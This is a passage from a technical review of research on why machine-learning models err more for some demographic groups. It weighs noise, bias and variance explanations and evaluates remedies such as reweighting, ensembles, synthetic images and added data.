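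The learning curves for the two groups had extrapolated intercepts of 0.0011 and 0.0013. Chen and colleagues inferred that noise contributes almost nothing to the gap and that bias and variance explain more of it.

An intercept of 0.0011 probably means that the curves had not yet begun to flatten, in which case the data can't be used to estimate either group's noise or the difference between them. If the intercept were accurate, the text of a review would almost completely determine its rating, given enough data, and a model that predicted whole stars could be one star off only about once in 900 reviews. That is hard to believe, because two readers can write much the same praise and give four stars and five. The intercept is also extrapolated far beyond the data. Even if the excess error halved every time the training set quadrupled, reducing it from 0.224 to the size of the intercept would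 take more than 400 million reviews.

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of adding reviews of women's books. They trained a linear regression on 1,939 reviews of men's books and increased the number of reviews of women's books from 10% of that number to 100%. The error on women's books fell far below both the error on men's books and the random forest's 0.358. They concluded that collecting more reviews of women's books might eliminate the gap.

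But 1,939 reviews of women's books were already available for training. The random forest had used about as many, together with roughly 8,700 reviews of men's books. The linear regression therefore did better on women's books without any new reviews, so the improvement must have come from removing most of the men's reviews or from changing the learner.

If removing men's reviews caused the change, the original problem was mainly bias. As in Fallah and colleagues' analysis, the shared model would have fitted the larger group at the expense of the smaller one. Giving more weight to the existing reviews of women's books, or training a separate model on them, might then work as well as collecting new ones. The women's error also ended up far below the men's when both had the same number of reviews. This is odd because their errors should have been about equal if sample size were the only difference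 between the groups.

### A shortage of data or a harder task

Training on one group at a time is a cleaner test. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, discuss a 2020 study that did this with chest X-rays. Models trained only on women's X-rays still performed worse on women than on men for some conditions, such as a collapsed lung, and no condition clearly showed the opposite pattern. This may be because breast tissue obscures part of the image. If so, collecting more images of the same kind would not remove the difference.

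Petersen and colleagues build on the decomposition of Chen and colleagues but group its terms by what a developer can do about them. A model underperforms on a group when bias or variance makes it do worse than the best possible model would. A group's task is more difficult when noise would make even the best possible model do worse on that group than on others. Training on one group alone avoids a compromise between the groups, but it doesn't fully isolate noise, because the chosen type of network could still suit men's images better, or women's images could vary more and need more examples.

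A model can also become more accurate for a group when it is trained on fewer examples from that group. In an earlier study of brain scans, Petersen and colleagues replaced some of the men in the training set with an equal number of women, and the model became slightly better at recognising Alzheimer's disease in both sexes. They suggest that this can happen when the same pattern applies to both groups but is noisier in one, because the model learns more from the less noisy group's examples.

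Kumar and Cui (2026), in *Data Representation Bias and Conditional Distribution Shift Drive Predictive Performance Disparities*, separated two of these causes by simulation. They predicted traits from 3,000 genetic variants in 100,000 simulated people, most of whom had European ancestry. They varied the smaller group's share from 10% to 50% and how closely the variants' effects matched between groups. The inherited share of each trait was the same for everyone, so noise could not cause a gap.

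When one network served both groups, the gap nearly vanished if the groups were equally large or if the variants had the same effects in both. When each group had its own network, only sample size affected the gap. Comparing shared and separate models can therefore help show whether a gap comes from a compromise between groups or from a shortage of data. Chen and colleagues report that separate models raised the error of both groups in preliminary tests, because each model had fewer examples. This suggests the compromise added less error than the loss of data would have, but they don't give figures or say which datasets they tested.

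Another approach is to alter the data and measure how the gap changes. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) studied models that outline the chambers of the heart in scans. These models can be less accurate for whichever race is rarer in the training data. The researchers trained a separate network to classify scans as coming from a Black or a White person. Its accuracy was 96% on whole images, 91% with the heart blurred and only 55% on images cropped tightly around the heart. The differences between the groups' images therefore lay mostly outside the heart, in features such as fat under the skin. Training the outlining models on cropped images reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

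That result may not carry over to other organs. *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI images* (2025) trained models on different proportions of Black and White patients. Even when the training data included only White patients, overlap with the correct outline differed between the two groups by just 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

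### Comparing similar people

Even an optimal model can make more errors about one group when the groups contain different kinds of people, as the earlier lending example showed. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) propose checking for this by reweighting the whole population to match a group on some characteristic, then comparing the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group.

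In the lending example, the optimal model was wrong about 5% of applicants with steady incomes and 30% of those with irregular ones, so its error rate was 25% in a group where only 20% had steady incomes. If the bank reweights all its applicants so that 20% have steady incomes, the model's error rate across them is also 25%. The mix of incomes therefore explains the group's high error rate.

Reweighting would explain the error gap just as well if the model were bad. Suppose the model predicted "default" for everyone with an irregular income. It would misclassify 70% of them, and the group's error rate would be 57%. The reweighted population would also have an error rate of 57%, even though much of this error would be statistical bias. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate errors due to poor fit from those that an optimal model would also make.

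Researchers applied the method to newer census data to compare racial and ethnic groups. When predicting incomes above $50,000, differences in the features explained much of the variation in performance, and adding each person's group to the model's inputs helped only a little. When predicting who had public health insurance, differences in the features generally did not explain the gaps, and adding group improved predictions for nearly every group. The two tasks therefore call for different models, even though their data come from the same survey.

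A similar comparison helped explain why a hospital model worked better for a small minority. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) examined a model that predicts persistent opioid use after surgery. Black patients made up less than 5% of the 24,040 patients, but the model's AUC was 0.93 for them and 0.86 for White patients. When the researchers matched each Black patient with the most similar White patient, the AUC for those White patients rose to 0.88.

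The Black patients' risks were more varied, and a mixture of very high and very low risks is easier to rank than a set of similar ones. Ladhania and colleagues suggest that unequal care or faulty measurement may have produced the difference between the patients, but matching can't confirm that. A gap of about 0.05 remained after matching, though it was no longer statistically significant, partly because the matched comparison included far fewer White patients.

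AUC depends only on how a model ranks X-rays, so two groups can have the same AUC but different error rates once doctors apply a cutoff. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. No model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups at either hospital. But at one hospital, 107 models had significant differences in false positive rates, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition. At the other, 54 models had significant differences, with a median of 6 extra false alarms per 100.

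This pattern appears when a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall. Chen and colleagues had seen something similar in intensive care, where the model had a high false positive rate but a low false negative rate for Asian patients. The pattern persisted in models that Lotfinia and colleagues trained on racially balanced image data, so balancing the data was not enough to remove it. They suggest checking the cutoff for each group before retraining a model, but did not test whether changing it would help.

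### Searching for subgroups automatically

The topic model in the intensive-care study has a more recent counterpart in medical imaging. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They then clustered 22,281 test images into 15 subgroups, using the model's predictions and image features from a separate, non-medical network for images and text. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these subgroups, but only from 80% to 95% across groups defined by recorded characteristics such as age, race and other diagnoses.

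The wider range is partly due to the method. In the subgroup with 61% accuracy, the model labelled almost every image as an enlarged heart, and 61% of the images did show one. Because the clustering used the model's predictions, it could group these images together by design. Doctors can use the result to decide where to look, but the errors could come from ambiguous images as easily as from a flaw in the model. A subgroup with many pacemaker patients was more informative, because it could lead researchers to a specific feature that causes the model's errors. Several other subgroups had no clear explanation in the more than 80 recorded characteristics.

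*Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) offers a way to investigate such subgroups further by comparing a subgroup's observed AUC with the AUC expected from its range of predicted risks. If the risks are all similar, a low AUC is unsurprising. If they vary widely and the observed AUC is still much lower than expected, the paper calls this "unambiguous model failure" and recommends changing the model's structure. But a well-chosen model trained on too few members of the subgroup could fail in the same way, so more data might be a better remedy.

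In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) try to choose between remedies before collecting more data. Their method, AEquity, trains a network to compress and reconstruct a small sample from each group, and uses the learning curve to score how hard the group's data are to learn. They use these scores to recommend either a balanced sample or extra data from one group.

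The scores have two weaknesses as diagnostic tools. Reconstructing a patient's features doesn't test how well they predict the outcome, so a group whose features are easy to reconstruct can still have very noisy outcomes. The recommendations also don't always follow from the scores. For predicting five-year mortality in an American health survey, the score was 7.0 for White people and 6.6 for Black people, where a higher score means harder to learn. The paper's stated rule was therefore to prioritise data from White people, but the researchers prioritised data from Black people. This reduced the gap in AUC but did not confirm the diagnosis.

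### Whether unequal error is unfair

Chen and colleagues assume for the purposes of their paper that the gaps they study are discriminatory. *One Size Fits None* (2025) similarly argues that a medical model can be considered unfair if it is supposed to perform equally well for different groups but has substantial gaps. The argument is strongest when errors harm the people they concern. A patient whose illness a model misses is harmed even if the optimal model would have missed it too. Noise also results partly from human choices. The patients in Zink and colleagues' study were harder to predict because the health system had recorded less about them, and it could have collected more information by asking them.

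Pfohl and colleagues argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness, because fairness depends on how decisions based on the model affect people. In the income study, for example, the random forest made far more errors about men but misclassified a larger share of high-earning women as low earners. Chen and colleagues were concerned that underestimating a group's salaries could weaken its position in the job market. Reducing errors about men would have narrowed the overall gap without helping those women.

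An algorithm can also be seriously unfair even when it performs equally well for different groups. Gulamali and colleagues discuss a well-known algorithm that predicted health-care costs equally well for Black and White patients. Hospitals used the predicted costs to measure need, but less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs.

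Petersen and colleagues accept that equal performance on a test set is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, but they still consider it the right long-term goal for medicine. They want to reach it by improving predictions for the worse-off group, with new measurements if necessary, and they reject making them worse for anyone else. This seems the most sensible position for diagnosis, where everyone benefits from an accurate answer. It is less convincing for loans or bail, where a more accurate prediction can hurt the person it concerns.

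People who agree on a definition of fairness may still disagree about a particular gap. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) points out that the same data can fit opposing accounts of how they arose. If one group's records show less disease, its members may be healthier, or doctors may have underdiagnosed them. A model that reproduces the difference is accurate in the first case and harmful in the second, and only evidence from outside the dataset can show which is true.

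## Trials of remedies for groups with higher error

Trying a remedy can test an explanation for a group's extra error, because a more stable learner should reduce error that comes from variance, while only better measurements should reduce error that comes from noise. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* made the boldest claim about the cause in 2022, when it argued that error gaps in modern image classifiers come almost entirely from variance.

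### The argument for variance

Like Chen and colleagues, the paper splits the error gap between groups $A$ and $B$ into differences in noise, bias and variance. For simple models, it assumes that noise and bias are much larger than variance. Under this assumption, a group's training error is a good guide to its error on new cases, so a method that equalises the groups' training errors should roughly equalise their errors on new cases too.

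Deep neural networks can fit almost any training set perfectly, even one with random labels. The paper infers that their bias is close to zero. It also sets the noise to zero, because most image datasets record only one label per image and so contain no disagreements. That leaves

$$\text{error gap}\approx|\bar V_A-\bar V_B|.$$

Many fairness methods fail on deep networks, possibly because they penalise differences between the groups' training errors, and a network that makes no training errors has no such differences. If the gap in test error comes from variance, the natural remedy would be to reduce variance in the worse-off group by training on more examples of it, or more varied ones.

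### A perfect training score can hide bias

Bias, as Domingos defines it, can be large on new examples even when training error is zero. A one-nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors on its training data, since each example is its own nearest neighbour, but its most frequent prediction for a new example across training sets can still be wrong. A deep network with zero training error can also have large bias on new examples.

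The paper's experiments used CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as hats and smiles. In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the same photographs to recognise blond hair. A single network classified about 92% of all the photographs correctly, but only 9.44% of those in the group they call "male". That group must be blond men, who make up about 1% of the collection, because misclassifying about 90% of all men would have pulled the overall accuracy far below 92%.

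Suppose 9.44% is the typical accuracy on blond men of networks trained on different samples. The main prediction for a man is right only if at least half of the networks are right about him, so it can be right for at most 18.9% of blond men. Some of the other 81% or more may have the wrong recorded hair colour, but surely not most of them, so the bias is very large.

*Leveling Down* supports its claim that bias vanishes by citing *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), which found only that bias falls steadily as networks get wider. That study attributed most of the accuracy lost on data unlike the training data to increased bias. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) reported that in deep networks, the variance on each example is at most approximately equal to the squared bias. That result doesn't use Domingos's zero-one definitions, but it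 is hard to reconcile with a variance far larger than the bias.

### One label per image can hide noise

When each image has only one label, as when soft labels come from a single rater, the estimated noise is zero regardless of the true noise. Noise in loan repayment would also be estimated as zero, because each loan has only one observed outcome.

For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two people independently labelled 1,000 CelebA photographs. They disagreed about eyeglasses in only 3 photographs, but for the least consistent attributes they disagreed in 150 or more. If their labels can be treated as independent draws from the same distribution, the Cover-Hart inequality puts the noise between 8% and 15% when the disagreement rate is 15%. *MAAD-Face* (2020) compared CelebA's own labels with human judgments and estimated that the labels were 85% accurate.

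*Leveling Down* partly guards against this problem. Its main comparison uses 13 attributes whose label quality doesn't depend on sex, which should limit the difference in noise between men and women. But one of the 13 is "mouth slightly open", and *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) points out that CelebA's labels for it contain many errors even though human annotators agree on it. Under the theory of error gaps, equal noise also doesn't cancel out of a gap in error rates.

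A narrower version of the argument is still correct. If a network makes no training errors, developers need separate data to find out which group it will misclassify more often. But its errors on new photographs could come from bias, variance or noise, so more training data wouldn't necessarily remove them.

### Fairness methods that made both groups worse off

The paper compared seven fairness methods with unmodified networks. For each of the 13 attributes, the researchers measured accuracy for men and women separately, then averaged the results for the better-off and worse-off sex. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the gap in false negative rates before and after.

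| Method | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the examples | −0.31 | −0.46 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Learning sex, then discounting it | +0.03 | −0.13 | 15.2 → 15.1 |
| Separate output layers for each sex | −0.62 | −0.59 | 15.2 → 9.6 |
| Hiding sex from the network | −0.51 | −1.44 | 15.2 → 18.9 |
| Adding balanced synthetic images | −0.43 | −0.29 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
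| Penalising unequal scores | −0.04 | −2.28 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| Blending images across groups | −3.43 | −5.08 | 8.0 → 3.6 |

All seven methods lowered the worse-off group's accuracy, and six also lowered the better-off group's. Philosophers call it "levelling down" when equality comes from making the better-off worse off, but here the worse-off group lost accuracy too.

The penalty method adds a term to the training loss for the squared difference between the average scores of men and women with the attribute. The gap in false negative rates shrank because both rates rose, from 26% and 39% to 44% and 48%. A network that never predicted the attribute would have no gap, since it would miss every case in both groups.

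The gap in accuracy grew under five of the seven methods, and under the penalty method it rose from 4.3 to 6.6 points. The paper's own figures therefore don't support its claim that accuracy fell more for the better-off groups. With separate output layers, accuracy fell for both groups, but so did the false negative rate, from 28% to 24% for one group and from 43% to 34% for the other. The networks predicted the attribute more often, so they missed fewer cases but produced more false positives.

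*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) repeated the comparison more broadly, testing 13 methods on seven image datasets against an ordinary network with carefully tuned settings. On CelebA, 11 of the 13 lowered the worse-off group's accuracy. One of the 13, RandAugment, randomly distorts training images and has no fairness goal. The other 12 were compared with the baseline 83 times across the datasets. Both groups did worse in 39 of these comparisons, and both did better in 22. Many of the differences were small, but the results give little reason to expect a fairness method to help the worse-off group.

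Adjusting a finished model can level down too. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested a method that changes decision cutoffs to equalise false positive and false negative rates. Overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy both fell by 13.3 points. Changing cutoffs cannot make the scores for the hardest group more informative, so the method reached parity by raising the other groups' error rates towards that group's.

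### Synthetic photographs for the worse-off group

*Leveling Down* proposed its own remedy, g-SMOTE, which creates new training photographs. It uses a generative adversarial network, a model that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. The version in the paper can also turn a photograph back into such a list. The method works as follows:

1. Convert a photograph into its list of numbers, and find similar photographs with the same label.
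2. Pick a few of them at random, and choose a random point in the space between them.
3. Turn that point into a new image, and give it the shared label.

An adaptive version repeatedly checks which group has the lowest accuracy on separate data and creates images for that group.

In the comparison with 13 attributes, the adaptive version raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 90.14% to 90.36% and left the better-off group's almost unchanged. The version without targeting did about as well, reaching 90.35% and slightly raising the better-off group's accuracy. In another test, with 10,000 training photographs and 32 attributes, the adaptive version raised worst-group accuracy on 28 attributes, by at most 0.9 points (for wavy hair), and lowered it on 2.

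These gains are consistent but very small. The researchers reported each network's peak accuracy on the evaluation photographs, which makes a gain of 0.2 points harder to trust. The adaptive version improved accuracy for the worse-off group, but the gap in false negative rates grew from 12.5 to 14.3 points, and the higher of the two rates rose from 39% to 40%.

RandAugment, which applies ordinary distortions, helped more than g-SMOTE. On the same 13 attributes, RandAugment alone raised worst-group accuracy from 89.15% to 90.17%, g-SMOTE alone raised it to 89.63%, and the two together raised it to 90.33%. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, RandAugment left neither group noticeably worse off on any of the seven datasets, but the gap between groups widened on five because the better-off group gained more.

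Another experiment in *Leveling Down* tests its diagnosis better. For each attribute, the researchers divided people into four groups, men and women with and without the attribute, and varied the number of real photographs.

| Four groups, 32 attributes | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 photographs | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| 160,000 photographs | 87.4% | 61.7% |
| 160,000, with g-SMOTE | 87.3% | 61.8% |
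| 160,000, with adaptive g-SMOTE | 85.8% | 68.1% |

Sixteen times as many photographs did not substantially reduce the worst group's errors, though they should have if variance caused most of them. Extra variety didn't help either. Only the adaptive version helped, but it also changed the mix of groups in the training data and lowered average accuracy. This looks like the trade-off between groups that Fallah and colleagues analysed. Because the groups here depend on the true label, their errors also depend heavily on the network's threshold for answering "yes".

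### Ensembles

Ensembling is a direct way to reduce variance. Ko and colleagues (2023) averaged the predictions of 20 networks that had the same design and training data but different random starting points. With one common design, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, rose from 49.7% to 59.1% on the ten hardest classes and from 92.0% to 94.2% on the ten easiest. Part of the larger gain may be an artefact, because the researchers chose the hardest classes by a single network's accuracy, and some were probably hard for that network by chance.

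The blond men are a fairer test, since the researchers didn't choose them by accuracy. The ensemble classified 21.8% of them correctly, up from 9.44% for the single network. That is slightly above 18.9%, the most a majority vote could achieve if the networks' average accuracy were 9.44%. The single network may have been worse than most, or a few confident networks may have outweighed the others when the predictions were averaged. The ensemble still misclassified 78% of blond men, so reducing variance left most of the errors in place.

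Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* that ensembles often don't produce fairness, contrary to Ko and colleagues' conclusion that it "naturally emerges" from them. They tested ensembles of ten networks on 15 tasks with chest X-rays and photographs of faces, and compared groups by age, sex and race. Accuracy rose for both groups in every task, but the gap in false negative rates widened in nine tasks and narrowed in four. Many of these changes were too small to be significant.

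One task was to judge from a photograph whether a person was at least 40. The ensemble raised accuracy from 79.4% to 81.6%. But the gap in false negative rates between women and men grew from 15.3 to 17.1 percentage points, because the men's rate fell while the women's stayed the same. Women did benefit from fewer false positives.

Schweighofer and colleagues attribute such differences to how much the networks disagree about each group. Ensembles help most in the group where disagreement causes the most error, which may be the group that already has fewer errors. This is a real example of the earlier theoretical result that reducing variance can widen the gap.

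They also offset the effect by using separate cutoffs for men and women, which reduced the ensemble's gap in the age task from 17.1 to 15.7 points with no loss of accuracy. This is a much less ambitious goal than full parity, which came with a 13.3-point loss in the audit study.

An ensemble can also fail a small group if most of its models are wrong about that group. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, dealt with this by first adjusting each model to detect at least a set share of the positive cases in every group. They proved that if the models' errors are independent, a share above 50% ensures that voting doesn't reduce any group's detection rate.

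They tested this on medical images in which the smallest group had as few as 60 positive cases. Their score is the best achievable accuracy when every group's detection rate must exceed some minimum, averaged over minimums from 50% to 100%. On a set of skin images, a single model scored 51.3%, an ordinary ensemble 57.0% and an ensemble of adjusted models 67.7%, so most of the improvement came from the adjustment. The score combines accuracy with the worst group's detection rate, so it doesn't show how each group's total error changed.

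### Data from other sources

More training data should reduce variance, but the added data often come from a different source. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this problem in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using records from 12 American hospitals. They predicted deaths in intensive care from each patient's first 24 hours, with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients per hospital. Adding a second hospital's patients raised the AUC by 0.08 in one case and lowered it by 0.01 in another.

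To choose better data to add, researchers trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart and treated the hospitals as similar if the classifier performed poorly. They then added data from the three most similar hospitals. This had opposite effects on groups at two hospitals.

| | Hospital 443 | Hospital 199 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 58% → 83% | 75% → 50% |
| Gap between best and worst groups | 33 → 5 points | 20 → 45 points |

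At hospital 443, the best group's accuracy fell from 91% to 88%, while at hospital 199 it stayed at 95%. Adding a mixture of patients from all the hospitals instead widened the gap at hospital 443 to 41 points. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the unstable results. The worst groups' accuracies match 7 and 10 correct predictions out of 12, and 3 and 2 out of 4, so these groups may have been very small.

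The trial therefore can't show whether the added data helped the intended groups, but it does show that "collect more data" is incomplete advice, because records from a different hospital can reduce variance while adding bias if the same symptoms mean something different there. The earlier test with book reviews also changed more than the amount of data.

### Additional features

*Data-IQ* (2022) sorts records by how clearly a model can predict their outcomes. In the researchers' test, adding records to a dataset revealed noise without reducing it. The share of records they classed as ambiguous rose, because more people with similar features turned out to have different outcomes.

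Schweighofer and colleagues designed an experiment to study ensembles, but it also works as a controlled trial of adding a feature. Networks had to tell T-shirts from shirts, and each example contained a picture of a garment and a second picture. For one group, the second picture was always random dots. For the other, the researchers gradually replaced the dots with a picture of another garment of the same class.

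| Real content in the second picture | Accuracy, one network | Gap in false negative rates | Accuracy, ensemble | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 1.5 | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 86.0% | 3.3 | 87.6% | 4.7 |
| 40% | 87.1% | 6.9 | 89.6% | 10.5 |
| 100% | 88.0% | 7.9 | 91.0% | 13.3 |

The accuracy figures combine both groups, but only one received extra information, so that group presumably made most of the gains. The extra information opened a gap between the groups where there had been almost none. Giving the other group the same information should close the gap.

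Adding the second picture raised a single network's accuracy by 3.6 points and the ensemble's by 6.1. The more informative inputs also made the networks' predictions differ more from one another, so part of the benefit appeared only after averaging. This is consistent with Lundberg and colleagues' warning that adding features can replace noise with variance.

With real people, the closest comparison is the rise in sensitivity that Zink and colleagues got from adding self-reported conditions.

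### Separate models and larger models

When a shared model is too simple to fit two groups, a separate model for each could remove the bias. Tan and colleagues tested such a method on seven datasets. Compared with the ordinary network, it improved results for both groups on one dataset and worsened them for both on three.

Its worst failure was on photographs of land birds and water birds, grouped by background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 84% to 64%, and the gap grew from 3 to 20 points. In the training photographs, land birds mostly appear on land and water birds on water, so each separate classifier had few training examples of one of the two classes. Dividing the data had also worsened Chen and colleagues' separate models.

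Using a larger model can add flexibility without dividing the data. Tan and colleagues compared models of different sizes that answer questions about images, released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives averages over five datasets for the smallest and largest model in each family, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Family | Size | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 → 34 | 66.1% → 66.9% | 3.9 → 7.3 |
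| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 → 72 | 75.7% → 76.3% | 2.9 → 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 → 27 | 61.6% → 74.4% | 10.5 → 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 → 90 | 69.3% → 70.5% | 10.1 → 11.1 |

The worst group did better with the largest model in every family, but the gap widened in three of the four. Worst-group accuracy didn't rise steadily with model size, and the middle-sized Qwen model reached only 68.2%. Tan and colleagues found that switching families usually made more difference than choosing a larger model. The models had no training on these tasks, so the comparison doesn't show what a larger model would do for a bank or hospital that trains on its own records.

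### Remedies without a direct trial

*Leveling Down* recommends repeatedly finding the worst-off group and collecting more real data about it, but its targeted experiments used synthetic images. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether laboratory results would reduce errors about cancer patients. Lotfinia and colleagues suggested checking each group's cutoff but didn't test that either.

None of these trials first estimated all three terms for each group and then compared the remedy recommended on that basis with the alternatives. A direct test would start with the same people and the same learner each time and add only examples, only features or only flexibility. It would need enough people in the smallest group to measure that group's error reliably, which the hospital study probably lacked.
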